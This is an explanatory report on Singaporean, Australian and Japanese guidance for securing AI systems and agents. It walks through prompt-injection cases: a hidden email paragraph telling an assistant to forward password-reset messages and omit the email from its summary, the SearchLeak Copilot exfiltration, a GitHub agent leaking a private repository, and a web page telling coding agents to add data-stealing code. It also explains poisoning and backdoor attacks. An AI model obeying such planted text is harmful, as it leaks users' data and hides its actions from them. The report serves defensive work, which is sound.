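# Cyber agency guidance on securing AI systems and AI agents in Singapore, Australia and Japan

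## Who publishes this advice, and what makes an AI agent a security problem?

An AI system is software built around a machine-learning model, and like other software it needs protection. Attackers may steal its data, tamper with its components or manipulate its output. Since 2024, government bodies in Singapore, Australia and Japan have published advice on preventing this. Most of it takes a lifecycle approach, grouping security measures by stage, from planning and development through operation to disposal. A specific measure, such as an access limit, a filter or a log, is called a control.

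The newer documents concern AI agents. In an AI agent, a model plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools, which are external functions or services such as search, email, a database or code execution. An agentic AI system consists of one or more agents and their tools, memory, permissions and connections. A person has to act on a chatbot's bad answer before it affects anything outside the chat, but an agent may act on the same error itself, for example by sending an email.

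### The agencies

In Singapore, one body publishes this advice, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA). It was formed in 2015 and is part of the Prime Minister's Office, though the Ministry of Digital Development and Information manages it. CSA says in *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) that it oversees national cyber security and works with the lead body in each sector to protect critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind essential services. It addresses its AI documents to system owners, the organisations responsible for an AI system.

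Australia's advice comes from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence service that collects foreign signals intelligence, defends against cyber threats and, when the government directs it to, runs offensive cyber operations abroad. Its Australian Cyber Security Centre leads the government's efforts to improve cyber security and publishes under the name ASD's ACSC. ASD's ACSC wrote its main document on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with agencies in four other countries: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

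New Zealand's advice on agents is therefore the same text. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on its website on 1 May 2026, with a New Zealand address for questions.

In Japan several bodies publish this advice, and an organisation there has to consult more than one of them. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications wrote the national guidelines on technical measures for AI security. It also maintains the AI Guidelines for Business with the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and these cover safety, fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security. The newer National Cybersecurity Office opened on 1 July 2025, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan in *Opening Ceremony of the National Cybersecurity Office* (2025). The national strategy of that December centralised the analysis and neutralisation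 of threats under the office, as MLex reported in *Japan releases national cybersecurity strategy* (2025).

Two more Japanese bodies supply much of the practical material. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) started work in February 2024. It studies evaluation methods for the government, collects the latest work from industry and universities, and deals with its counterparts abroad. Twelve ministries and agencies, including the National Cybersecurity Office, take part, along with five related organisations. Its secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. (The institute's 2026 presentation also calls IPA the "Innovation Platform Agency" in English.) IPA also publishes its own news bulletins and training material on AI security.

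### From the 2024 guidelines to the 2026 documents on agents

Singapore moved first, and its 2024 guidelines say little that is specific to agents. Documents on agents followed from late 2025:

- 15 October 2024: CSA launched its Guidelines and Companion Guide on securing AI systems, after a consultation that drew 28 submissions from AI and technology companies, cyber security firms and professional associations.
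- 22 October 2025: CSA opened a consultation on a draft supplement about agents, which it announced in *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners* (2025). A day later came a discussion paper with a confusingly similar title, *Securing Agentic AI: A Discussion Paper* (2025), by CSA and the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI.
- 27 March 2026: Japan's communications ministry issued its technical guidelines. A subcommittee had worked on the subject since September 2025, and the draft attracted 52 comments, according to the ministry's *Results of the public comment solicitation* (2026). The documents exist only in Japanese.
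- 1 May 2026: ASD's ACSC and its partners released their guidance on agents.
- 17 June 2026: CSA published the finished addendum, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), for use alongside the 2024 documents.
- 31 July 2026: IPA issued a handbook on the safe use of generative AI and AI agents, *生成 AI および AI エージェントを安全に活用するための手引書* (2026). Its authors were trainees in IPA's programme for industrial cyber security specialists.

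All of this advice is voluntary. CSA calls its *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024) "not mandatory" but strongly encourages system owners to consider them, and it presents the controls in the Companion Guide as measures that owners may consider. ASD's ACSC and its partners make recommendations, some of them blunt, and the Japanese ministries issue guidelines. An organisation breaks no rule by ignoring the advice, but it may still break other laws, such as those on personal data, if a leak follows.

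### Protecting AI and defending against AI

"AI security" can refer to several kinds of work. Japan's cybersecurity strategy of December 2025 distinguishes three: making AI itself secure ("Security for AI"), using AI to defend computer systems ("AI for Security"), and dealing with attackers who misuse AI. IPA's *AI セキュリティ短信 2026 年 8 月号* (2026), a digest of AI security news, sorts its items under these headings and adds AI safety as a fourth. The advice discussed here belongs to "Security for AI".

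The agencies cover attackers' use of AI in separate publications. ASD's ACSC (2026) describes how malicious actors build AI models into their operations to automate reconnaissance and develop attack tools. On 18 May 2026, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office and eight other government bodies issued an alert to operators of critical infrastructure, *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026). They were responding to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the US company Anthropic had announced in April and that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The alert concerns faster attacks on any system, whether or not the operator uses AI.

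The categories overlap. IPA's bulletin describes a ransomware attack that, according to the security company Sysdig, a language model carried out from start to finish. The attacker got in through an exposed copy of Langflow, a platform for building AI applications, so a defender would have needed both kinds of advice. CSA's 2024 guidelines exclude fairness and transparency from their scope.

### The parts of an agent

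ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agentic AI system as a large language model (LLM) combined with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. By itself, the LLM can only take in text and generate more text. To use a tool, it generates a short structured request that names the tool and gives the details, such as "send email" with an address and a message. Ordinary software then runs the request, using whatever passwords or keys the organisation has supplied, and returns the result to the model as text.

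The model receives standing instructions from the developer and requests from users. The designer may also set triggers, which are conditions that start the agent automatically. For example, an arriving email can start the agent when nobody is at the keyboard. An agent's memory is text that the software saves and gives back to the model later, so a false entry can influence a task days after it was saved. Some agents also create sub-agents and give them parts of the job.

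Two open standards cover many of the connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets AI models discover and call tools. A tool's provider supplies a name and a written description, and the model chooses a tool based on the description. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents exchange messages and delegate tasks to one another. Both standards save developers from writing a new connector for every pairing, but they also bring in text from outside. ASD's ACSC and its partners point out that a tool can return arbitrary instructions to the model, that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that if one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who compromises the trusted agent can reach the agent that trusts it.

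### An email assistant and a hostile message

Suppose an office worker asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages and deal with the urgent ones. The assistant works in a loop:

1. It reads. The software gives the model its standing instructions, the worker's request and a list of tools.
2. It plans. The model generates a first step, which is to fetch the unread messages.
3. It acts. The software calls the mailbox tool.
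4. It observes. The text of the messages comes back and joins everything else the model has in front of it, and the loop starts again with a new plan.

An attacker sent one of the messages. It asks an ordinary question about an invoice, followed by a second paragraph in white type on a white background, which the worker doesn't notice. In that paragraph, the attacker tells the assistant to search the mailbox for password-reset messages, forward them to an outside address and leave this email out of the summary. At step 4, the model receives the paragraph as text in the same form as the worker's request, and nothing in that form reliably distinguishes the worker's instructions from the material to summarise. If the model's next plan includes the search and the forwarding, the software carries them out.

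This is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when, as here, the attacker hides the text in content the model reads instead of typing it into the chat. ASD's ACSC and its partners give a similar example, in which phishing emails contain prompts that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

The damage depends on what the organisation allows the assistant to do. The table compares different permissions for the same model and attack method, though the hidden request also varies.

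| What the assistant may do | Worst likely result |
|---|---|
| Read the messages the worker selects and display a summary | A false or incomplete summary |
| Read the whole mailbox and prepare drafts, which the worker sends | Private details in a draft, which the worker may or may not notice |
| Read the whole mailbox and send email | The attacker receives the password-reset messages |
| Read and change every inbox in the organisation | The attacker can also reach colleagues' mail |
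| Download and run files | Malware on the organisation's computers |

ASD's ACSC and its partners say that the privileges an organisation gives an agent "directly determine the level of risk". One of their examples of overly broad permissions is an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

An ordinary program is limited by its code as well as its permissions. A payroll program may have permission to delete the staff database but contain no code that does so. An agent has no such fixed list of actions. Its next step depends on the text it has just read, so an attacker who can insert text into what it reads can try to make it do anything its permissions allow. The assistant in the example is a confused deputy, the security term for a trusted program that someone tricks into using its permissions on their behalf. The attacker, who had no access to the mailbox, used the assistant's access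 instead.

The usual answer is least privilege, which means giving a user or agent only the access its task needs. Listing those permissions is harder than the table suggests, because an assistant can send data out through features nobody thought of as ways to send it. In June 2026 the security company Varonis published an example called SearchLeak, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, an assistant for office documents and mail. According to a summary by IPA, which relays such reports without vouching for them, the attack begins when the victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contains an instruction that looks like a search term. Copilot follows it, searches the victim's mail and writes the subject line of a message into the web address of an image. The browser requests that image while the answer is still appearing on the screen, before Microsoft's clean-up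 step has made it harmless. A browser rule blocks images from unknown sites but allows Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing then fetches the address from the attacker's server, which receives the stolen text as part of the request.

Nobody had given Copilot permission to email strangers, but it ran with the user's own permissions, so one click exposed mail, security codes, calendar entries and stored files. Microsoft has fixed the flaw. The patch closes one route for getting data out but doesn't reduce the assistant's access, which determined how much an attacker could reach.

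Permissions that look harmless individually can also be dangerous together. Researchers at Noma Labs tested this on GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents on the code-hosting site GitHub. Their agent could read other code repositories and post comments, both reasonable permissions for such an agent. The researchers used an indirect prompt injection to get it to copy the contents of a private repository into a public comment. This was a laboratory demonstration, and the bulletin records no victims, but it is a good reason to review an agent's permissions as a set, because each of these would have passed a separate check.

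Some vendors now try to stop data from leaving, as well as defending against instructions hidden in text. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data. It restricts web browsing to cached pages and aims to block the last stage of an attack, when data leaves. OpenAI acknowledges that malicious instructions can still arrive in a cached page or an uploaded file, and it does not promise that no data will escape. Users who want this protection also have to give up agent mode, which the setting switches off. An assistant that answers customers' emails has to read messages from strangers and send replies, so even strict least privilege would leave it with both permissions.

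## What do Singapore's 2024 guidelines ask for at each stage of an AI system's life?

CSA published its 2024 advice as two documents. The Guidelines on Securing AI Systems contain fourteen principles, most of them a paragraph long, which CSA wrote to last as the technology changes. The Companion Guide contains practical measures from industry and academia. In *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024), CSA calls it a "community-driven resource", developed with AI and cyber security practitioners. For example, the Guidelines advise system owners to monitor inputs, and the Companion Guide gives ways to do it.

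The Companion Guide has 51 controls, according to *Securing AI systems* (2025), a talk by Loh Chee Keong, CSA's lead consultant for AI security. Its main references are MITRE ATLAS, a public database of techniques for attacking AI, and the Top 10 lists of security risks from the software security community OWASP. Loh said the US National Security Agency's guide gave some specifics on deployment but fewer on development, and the United Kingdom's guidelines offered high-level principles for AI developers and service providers. CSA wrote its guide for organisations that adopt AI as well as those that build it.

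CSA consulted on the drafts from 31 July to 15 September 2024. It says the responses made the advice clearer and brought it closer to international standards, but the structure stayed the same. Rajah & Tann's *Public Consultation on Proposed Guidelines to Secure AI Systems* (2024), a law firm's summary of the draft, lists the same five stages, fourteen guidelines and four-step method as the final text. CSA promised to keep updating both documents, but it still dated them October 2024 when it published new material in a separate addendum on agents in June 2026.

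### Attacks on a model and its data

CSA divides the threats into two groups. The first is classical risks, which AI shares with other software. Attackers can break in, tamper with a component before it reaches the owner (a supply chain attack) or overload the system until it stops working (denial of service). The second is adversarial machine learning, in which attackers exploit how a model learns from data and responds to input.

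A toy spam filter is enough to show how the main attacks in the second group work. Suppose the filter counts the links in a message (L) and the uses of the word "prize" (P), and then calculates:

score = 2L + 3P + 1

The filter blocks any message that scores 8 or more. It learned the numbers 2, 3 and 1 from old messages that users had marked as spam or legitimate. A message with two links and two uses of "prize" scores 4 + 6 + 1 = 11, so the filter blocks it.

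- In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a finished model. Writing "pr1ze" both times reduces P to 0 and the score to 5, and the message gets through.
- In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data. If the attacker marks enough prize messages as legitimate before the next round of training, the filter may learn 0.5 where it used to have 3. The original message now scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and passes without any disguise. In a backdoor attack, which is a close relative, the altered model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears.
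- In an extraction attack, the attacker copies the model by questioning it. If the filter displays its scores, three test messages are enough. An empty message scores 1, a message with one link scores 3 and a message with one "prize" scores 4, so subtraction gives all three numbers. Modern models contain far too many numbers for this, and attackers instead collect a large set of questions and answers and train a substitute that behaves similarly.

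Attackers can also target the training data. In a membership inference attack, they try to find out whether a particular record was in it. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, confirming that someone's record was used reveals that person's diagnosis.

### Fourteen guidelines in five stages

Poisoning attacks take place before or during training, and evasion attacks after the system has gone live. This is a good reason for CSA's lifecycle approach, and the agency warns that hardening the model alone is not enough. It also expects owners to return to planning, development and deployment many times.

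The table shows all fourteen guidelines in shortened form. Measures with a three-part number are controls from the Companion Guide, and the others come from the Guidelines.

| Stage | Guideline | Threat or problem | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | 1.1 Raise awareness of security risks | Adopting AI without understanding its risks | Train developers, system owners and senior leaders |
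| | 1.2 Assess security risks | Effort spent on the wrong risks | Model the threats to the system, following industry standards |
| Development | 2.1 Secure the supply chain | Malicious or flawed data, models and software libraries | Use trusted sources (2.1.2) |
| | 2.2 Weigh security when choosing a model | Weaknesses particular to one type of model | Consider hardening the model (2.2.3) |
| | 2.3 Identify, track and protect AI assets | Theft of models, data, prompts and logs | Authenticate assets and keep track of versions |
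| | 2.4 Secure the development environment | Data leaks, poisoning and theft of the model | Restrict access and separate environments |
| Deployment | 3.1 Secure the infrastructure | Similar attacks on the live system | Firewalls and secure default settings |
| | 3.2 Prepare for incidents | Anything from a faulty chatbot to disrupted critical infrastructure | Plans for response, escalation and repair |
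| | 3.3 Release responsibly | Misuse, data breaches and manipulation | Benchmark and test models before use (3.3.2) |
| Operations and maintenance | 4.1 Monitor inputs | Input that someone has crafted to trick the system | Watch for attacks and suspicious activity (4.1.1) |
| | 4.2 Monitor outputs and behaviour | Intrusions and declining performance | Human checks on output where viable (4.2.2) |
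| | 4.3 Build security into updates | New data or a new model that changes behaviour | Consider and manage the risks of an update |
| | 4.4 Set up vulnerability disclosure | Flaws that monitoring misses | A way for users to report what they find |
| End of life | 5.1 Dispose of data and models properly | Leaks of confidential training data | Secure destruction |

The planning advice would suit almost any software project, but the development advice is more specific to AI. A downloaded model is essentially a very large file of numbers, and CSA warns that attackers can hide malware in those numbers and extract it later on the user's machine. CSA suggests that owners consider a software bill of materials, which is a list of every component in a product, along with code checks and databases of known flaws. The list helps an owner find every system that uses a faulty library. It is less useful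 against poisoning, because even a complete and accurate list of components doesn't show whether someone mislabelled the training data.

Guideline 2.2 involves a trade-off between models. The toy filter is easy to understand, and its owner can check every decision by hand, but anyone who sees a few scores can copy it. A large language model can handle messages the toy filter would misjudge, but CSA notes that such models can be vulnerable to manipulation through their input. The agency lists factors to consider, including complexity, explainability and the sensitivity of the training data, and lets the owner decide how to weigh them.

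CSA wants owners to test the system before release, and its launch announcement mentions red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. A test result applies only to the version tested, so guideline 4.3 matters, though CSA gives it only two sentences.

CSA warns that AI vendors might not keep a record of every prompt, for privacy reasons. An organisation that rents a model and keeps no log itself may therefore have little to investigate after an attack. Logs can also contain confidential material, and CSA includes them among the assets to protect under guideline 2.3.

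At the end of a system's life, the owner has to dispose of the model as well as the data. In the hospital example, an attacker who obtained the old model could use it to test whether a patient's record had been in the training set, even if the hospital had deleted the records.

### The four-step method, with a chatbot as the example

Few organisations could apply 51 controls to every system, and CSA doesn't ask them to. It recommends choosing controls in four steps:

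1. Assess the security risks to the AI system.
2. Prioritise them according to the level of risk, the impact and the available resources.
3. Choose controls and implement them across the lifecycle.
4. Evaluate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the controls, and decide whether to accept it or reduce it further.

Loh told the audience that an organisation can use its existing risk framework for steps 1, 2 and 4, so the Companion Guide focuses mostly on step 3. However, CSA recommends assessing AI systems more often than conventional software, because they learn from data rather than only following rules a programmer wrote.

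Loh's example of how to use the Companion Guide was a chatbot with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When someone asks such a chatbot a question, software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model, which uses them in its answer. The example's documents came from official websites, and the chatbot's owner got the model through a subscription to a trusted cloud provider.

The walkthrough deals with three risks. To address supply chain risk, the owner relies on the chatbot's model card, a document that describes the model, its data and the tests on it. According to the card, the model and data come from trusted sources, which satisfies control 2.1.2. To guard against denial of service, the owner limits how quickly requests can arrive. This would also slow down an extraction attack, which needs many requests, although Loh lists the limit only as a defence against overload.

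Prompt injection takes up the rest of the walkthrough, with a control at each of four points:

- The owner writes standing instructions that set boundaries for the model's answers. Loh counts this as model hardening (2.2.3).
- Before release, testers try ordinary questions, potentially problematic inputs that may have nothing to do with the chatbot's subject, and complex questions within the subject (3.3.2).
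- When the chatbot is running, a gateway detects and filters attempts to get around its instructions (4.1.1).
- The system manager regularly reviews the log files for odd answers, in case an injection has got past everything else (4.2.2).

The owner enters each control on a checklist as "yes", "no" or "not applicable", with a note on how the organisation has implemented it.

The arrangement is sensible because a later control can catch what an earlier one misses, but some of the controls are weak on their own. The chatbot may follow the attacker's text instead of its standing instructions. The tests only sample the chatbot's behaviour, and Loh acknowledges that AI behaviour can be probabilistic and hard to predict or replicate, so a chatbot that resists a hostile question once may not resist it the next time. A "yes" on the checklist records that the gateway exists but not how many injections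 it stops, which the owner needs to at least estimate for step 4.

In an invented example, an organisation scores each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplies the two scores, and accepts any result up to 6. Prompt injection against the chatbot gets 4 for likelihood but only 2 for impact, because all the documents are public. The risk is 4 × 2 = 8, which is above the limit. The owner estimates that the four controls reduce the likelihood to 2, so the residual risk is 2 × 2 = 4, and the owner accepts it.

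A year later the organisation lets the same chatbot change customers' bookings. The impact of an injection rises to 5 and the residual risk to 2 × 5 = 10, even though the model and the controls have not changed. CSA's method captures this increase if the owner repeats the assessment. The result still depends on the likelihood estimate of 2, which nothing in the checklist supports. If the gateway works badly and the true likelihood is 3, the residual risk is 15.

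### Applying the 2024 text to an agent

A chatbot that changes bookings is already partly an agent. The email assistant from the previous section is a harder test of the 2024 guidelines.

Much of that advice also applies to agents. CSA counts APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another, as part of the supply chain, so an owner can vet the assistant's mailbox tool under guideline 2.1. An agent needs incident plans and a way to report flaws as much as a chatbot does. CSA also knew about prompt injection in 2024, as an annex to the Guidelines reproduces the ATLAS matrix, which groups attack techniques by what the attacker wants to achieve. The matrix lists prompt injection under four aims: getting in, staying in, gaining privileges and evading defences. It also includes the compromise of plugins, which were an early form of tool. But CSA doesn't match these techniques to controls,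 and it names neither prompt injection nor plugin compromise in the fourteen guidelines.

The guidelines leave a bigger gap on permissions. The access controls in guidelines 2.4 and 3.1 protect the environments in which an organisation develops and runs its AI, so they mainly concern who can get into the system. The attack on the email assistant used access the assistant already had, so it needed no break-in. In the annex, CSA does recommend least privilege as an example of "traditional" good practice, alongside multi-factor authentication, and an owner could reasonably apply it to the assistant's mailbox permissions. But CSA doesn't explain how to decide which permissions a system needs when it chooses its own steps, or whether an assistant should inherit all the access of the worker who uses it.

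The scope of the Guidelines adds to the uncertainty. CSA excludes "cybersecurity risks introduced by AI systems", though it says some of its recommendations may overlap with them. For example, an AI assistant that forwards password-reset messages to a stranger endangers every account those messages can unlock, but on a strict reading the Guidelines don't cover that danger. Yet CSA opens them by warning that adopting AI can introduce risks to an organisation's other systems. The exclusion probably made little difference for a chatbot that only answered questions, but it is hard to maintain for an agent, because an agent often harms things outside the AI system itself.

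Monitoring applies to agents too, but the owner has to extend it. CSA's examples of inputs are queries, prompts and requests, but the hidden paragraph reached the email assistant in text that the mailbox tool returned. A gateway that checks only what the worker types would miss it. Reviewing outputs afterwards can also be too late. If the chatbot gives a bad answer, the system manager may find it in the log a week later and still be able to correct it, but nobody can recall the password-reset messages once the assistant has sent them. Guideline 4.2 covers "behaviour" as well as outputs, which is broad enough to include tool calls, but CSA's advice there is to watch for anomalies, and it doesn't specify which actions need a check beforehand.

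None of the fourteen guidelines deals with agents that instruct other agents. This is unsurprising, since CSA drew on the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which British and US agencies published with international partners in 2023. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) assesses that document against threats to multi-agent systems. It rates the 2023 advice on least privilege and separate environments as partly addressing some attacks on infrastructure, but finds nothing on how to verify a chain of trust between agents or on the fatigue that sets in when people have to approve too many requests. CSA's guidelines don't fill either gap. They do slightly better than the 2023 document on attacks that run up the owner's computing bill, because the matrix in their annex includes "cost harvesting".

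Disposal is incomplete as well, since guideline 5.1 covers data and models but not the passwords and keys that an agent leaves behind.

In a 2025 discussion paper, CSA and FAR.AI called conventional controls necessary but not sufficient for agentic systems. The 2026 addendum keeps the lifecycle approach and still starts with a risk assessment, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes. But owners now also have to consider how autonomous the system is and where in its workflows an attack could occur.

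## How does Singapore's 2026 addendum assess the risk of an agent?

Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of cybersecurity, announced the draft addendum at Singapore International Cyber Week in October 2025, and CSA issued version 1.0 in June 2026, almost six months after the consultation closed. CSA described both versions in almost the same words, as containing a method for identifying and assessing risks, controls for each stage of the lifecycle, and worked examples on coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection. The consultation therefore probably didn't change the basic design. In its *Request for Comment Response* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike welcomed the draft's focus on what agents can do.

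Owners still follow the four-step method from 2024, and the addendum's new tools mainly help with the first step, assessing the risks. An owner can assess a chatbot mostly by looking at its inputs and outputs, but an agent's owner also has to know what the agent can do, how freely it chooses its next step, and which of its steps an outsider's text can reach. CSA uses an existing tool to assess each of these, two from the chip maker NVIDIA and one from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency.

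### Autonomy levels

CSA adapted its autonomy levels, numbered 0 to 3, from NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, which describes how the company analyses threats to agents. The levels depend on whether a designer can list the system's possible execution paths in advance. An execution path is the sequence of model calls and tool calls that follows a single request.

| Level | NVIDIA's name | Who decides the next step | Possible paths | Example |
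|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inference API | Nobody, as one request leads to one call to one model | One | A service that runs a single model |
| 1 | Deterministic system | The designer, in an order that never varies | One, with several steps | A fixed series of models that screens possible drugs |
| 2 | Weakly autonomous system | The model, but only at decision points the designer has fixed | Several, which the designer can list | A system that searches company documents |
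| 3 | Fully autonomous system | The model, which can also revise its plan and decide when to stop | Too many to list | An agent that operates a computer |

Suppose a level 2 system has three decision points with two options at each. It has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible paths, and a designer can draw all of them. Now suppose a level 3 agent can use any of five tools at each step and can decide how many steps to take. There are 5 possible sequences of tools after one step, 25 after two and 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, after ten.

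The difference comes from loops. In a flow chart of a level 2 system, no arrow leads back to an earlier step, so every path ends. A level 3 agent can return to its planning step any number of times. The email assistant that read the hostile invoice message was at level 3 because it made a new plan after every result. The chatbot in Loh's walkthrough is harder to place. It is at level 1 if its software looks up documents for every question, and at level 2 if the model decides whether to look anything up.

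NVIDIA warns against reading the levels as a scale of danger. A higher level means the system's behaviour is harder to predict, but most of the risk comes from its tools. A level 3 agent that can only read public web pages and write a summary might mislead its reader, but it can do little other harm. A level 1 system that pays invoices can lose money even though it always follows the same steps in the same order.

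NVIDIA contrasts its approach with that of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and publishes software for building agents. Hugging Face's scale combines the danger of the tools and the complexity of the program into a quick rating of the whole system. NVIDIA separates the two so that a designer can examine each in detail. An owner who uses NVIDIA's levels learns how much work the rest of the assessment will take, but still has to find out how much harm the agent could do.

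### Taint tracing

NVIDIA says an attack on an AI application can work only if the attacker can get data into the system and that data can trigger a harmful effect further on. Taint tracing is a way to find out whether untrusted data can trigger such an effect. The owner marks each source of untrusted data, then follows the data to the end of the workflow, marking as tainted every step that receives it or receives output from a tainted step.

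A step is tainted if an attacker could influence it, even if it is harmless. Passing the data through a model does not remove the taint, because a model that summarises a hostile web page may repeat the page's instructions or follow them. NVIDIA considers a path especially risky if there is an LLM between the untrusted source and a sensitive tool. Sensitive tools include any that make a purchase, send an email, move a robot or otherwise act with the user's authority.

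At level 1, a designer can often solve the problem by reordering the steps. Suppose a company's system reads a supplier's web page, has a model write a notice about the new prices and choose its recipients, and then emails the notice. The page taints everything after it, so a hostile supplier could influence both the text and the list of recipients. If the model chooses the recipients before the system reads the page, the supplier can influence only the text. At level 2, the designer can examine each possible path in the same way, then rearrange it, clean the data or require a person's approval before a sensitive action.

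This stops working at level 3, where NVIDIA calls taint tracing in the general case "almost intractable". Almost any step can follow any other, so in principle the taint can reach the whole system. NVIDIA still recommends taint tracing at level 3, which is compatible with its warning if the tracing happens while the agent runs. Software can follow the path the agent takes without listing ten million possible ones. It marks the session when the agent first reads untrusted data, and from then on it blocks sensitive tools or asks a person to reauthorise them. NVIDIA is inconsistent about how necessary this is. It includes taint tracing among its recommended controls for level 3, but elsewhere it tells designers to consider it "if possible" and treats manual approval of all sensitive tools as a last resort.

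Tracing taint while an agent runs suits some agents better than others. The email assistant reads messages from strangers at the start of almost every task, so nearly everything it does afterwards is tainted, and a person ends up having to approve every sensitive action. An agent that looks up a customer's account and issues a refund before reading the customer's comments could do the sensitive part of its work without being marked as tainted.

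### GovTech's list of capabilities

The capability list comes from GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (ARC), a website that dates from July 2025, three months before CSA's draft. GovTech thanks CSA on the site for its feedback, so the two agencies' documents are not independent.

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, define a capability as an action that a system can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has. They list thirteen in three groups:

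| Group | What it covers | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | How the system analyses, plans and monitors its own work | Planning and goal management; delegating to other agents; choosing tools |
| Interaction | How it exchanges information with people and other systems | Conversation; images, audio and video; official communication; business transactions; internet and search access; operating a computer by mouse and keyboard; other programming interfaces |
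| Operational | What it does within its own computing environment | Running code; managing files and data; managing systems |

Khoo and colleagues give good reasons why an owner should not list an agent's tools instead. Several competing services let an agent search the web, and they create much the same risks, but a single connection to GitHub may let an agent both read proposed changes and alter the code. Rules for each tool would be inconsistent and soon out of date. A manager with no technical training can also understand "business transactions" more easily than the name of a payment interface.

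Some capabilities are defined more narrowly than their names suggest. A system has the official communication capability only if it sends messages on the organisation's behalf without human oversight, so an assistant that drafts letters for an employee to send does not have it. Choosing tools counts as a capability only if the agent has more than one tool, and GovTech's example research agent does not qualify because it has only web search. An owner may therefore be able to remove a capability from the agent's list by adding an approval step or taking away a tool.

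GovTech distinguishes baseline risks, which every agentic system has, from risks that come with a particular capability. Khoo and colleagues apply the framework to two hypothetical systems. They find 38 risks to assess for Researcher, which searches the web and writes reports, and 48 for Vibe Coder, which builds web applications. They say Vibe Coder has twice as many capability risks as Researcher. If both systems share the same baseline risks, there are 28 baseline risks, plus 10 capability risks for Researcher and 20 for Vibe Coder. Most of Researcher's risks would therefore be ones that every agentic system has.

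A governance team identifies these risks by combining a part or capability of the system with a way it could fail and the resulting harm. The agent may perform badly, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool may malfunction. For example, a malicious website could use prompt injection to manipulate an agent with internet access, or an agent that manages files could perform poorly and overload a database with repeated queries. Some combinations make no sense, and GovTech's team suggests keeping only the risks that research or real cases support.

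Khoo and colleagues criticise the other method that CSA borrowed, NVIDIA's taint tracing. They group it with approaches they consider highly complex, especially for developers without security training, and too dependent on human oversight. CSA was still sensible to combine the two methods, because almost anyone can complete a list of capabilities, and the owner can then trace data only to the tools identified as dangerous. That tracing is still necessary, though, and at level 3 it is difficult even for specialists.

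### VibeCoder, from the user's request to the finished application

CSA's most autonomous worked example is VibeCoder, a level 3 agent that a vendor runs for its customers. It builds web applications from customers' descriptions in ordinary language. Khoo and colleagues describe a similar system, GovTech's Vibe Coder, in enough detail to map its workflow. They identify seven capabilities. The table shows where six of them are used in the workflow, and the seventh, choosing tools, is used throughout.

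| Step | Capability | Whose data can influence it in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user describes the features and design | Conversation | The user's |
| 2. The agent plans the work | Planning and goal management | The user's |
| 3. The agent looks things up on the web | Internet and search access | The user's and the web's |
| 4. The agent writes the code and text | Managing files and data | The user's and the web's |
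| 5. The agent runs the code and sets up the systems behind it | Running code; managing systems | The user's and the web's |
| 6. The user looks at a preview and may ask for changes | Conversation | The user's and the web's |
| 7. The agent installs the application in a staging environment, a copy of the live setup for testing | Managing systems | The user's and the web's |

Untrusted data enters through the user's request in step 1 and the web search in step 3. In the first round, the web material does not affect the planning step. If the user asks for changes, the agent replans with access to that material, so both sources taint every step from the second round on. A level 3 agent may also search, write and replan several times before the user sees anything.

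The vendor of VibeCoder should also treat the user's request as untrusted, because its customers are strangers and it runs the code that its agent writes for them. According to NVIDIA, a user who injects instructions directly usually affects only that user's own session. But a malicious customer of VibeCoder could ask for a program that tries to reach other customers' files, and the damage might then spread beyond the session.

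Suppose an attacker publishes sample code for a booking calendar on the web, with hidden text telling any AI agent to add a few lines that send each customer's details to an outside address. VibeCoder finds the page in step 3, copies the calendar and the extra lines in step 4, and runs them in step 5. In step 6, the user sees a working calendar and approves it. Khoo and colleagues describe their version of VibeCoder as a product for non-technical users, so this human check is unlikely to catch the extra lines even if the agent displays them.

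CSA scores threats like this one the way the invented organisation scored its chatbot, by multiplying impact by likelihood, each rated from 1 to 5. It gives injection from the web an impact of 4 and a likelihood of 3, so the risk is 4 × 3 = 12, which it classes as medium-high. With the recommended controls, including filters on what the agent reads, CSA lowers the likelihood to 2, so the residual risk is 4 × 2 = 8, or medium.

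The matrix behind these scores comes from the risk assessment guide that CSA wrote for owners of critical information infrastructure. CSA's *Supplementary references* also includes a guide to threat modelling, the systematic search for ways an attack could happen, which an owner could use alongside the map of an agent's workflow. CSA's *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment for CII*, a set of answers to common questions, says that the practices in the risk assessment guide apply to all cyber security risk assessments. CSA strongly encourages the scale from 1 to 5 because shared scores help it to combine results from many organisations and warn them of systemic risks. This is a sensible reason to use a common scale, but organisations that use it can still judge the same threat differently.

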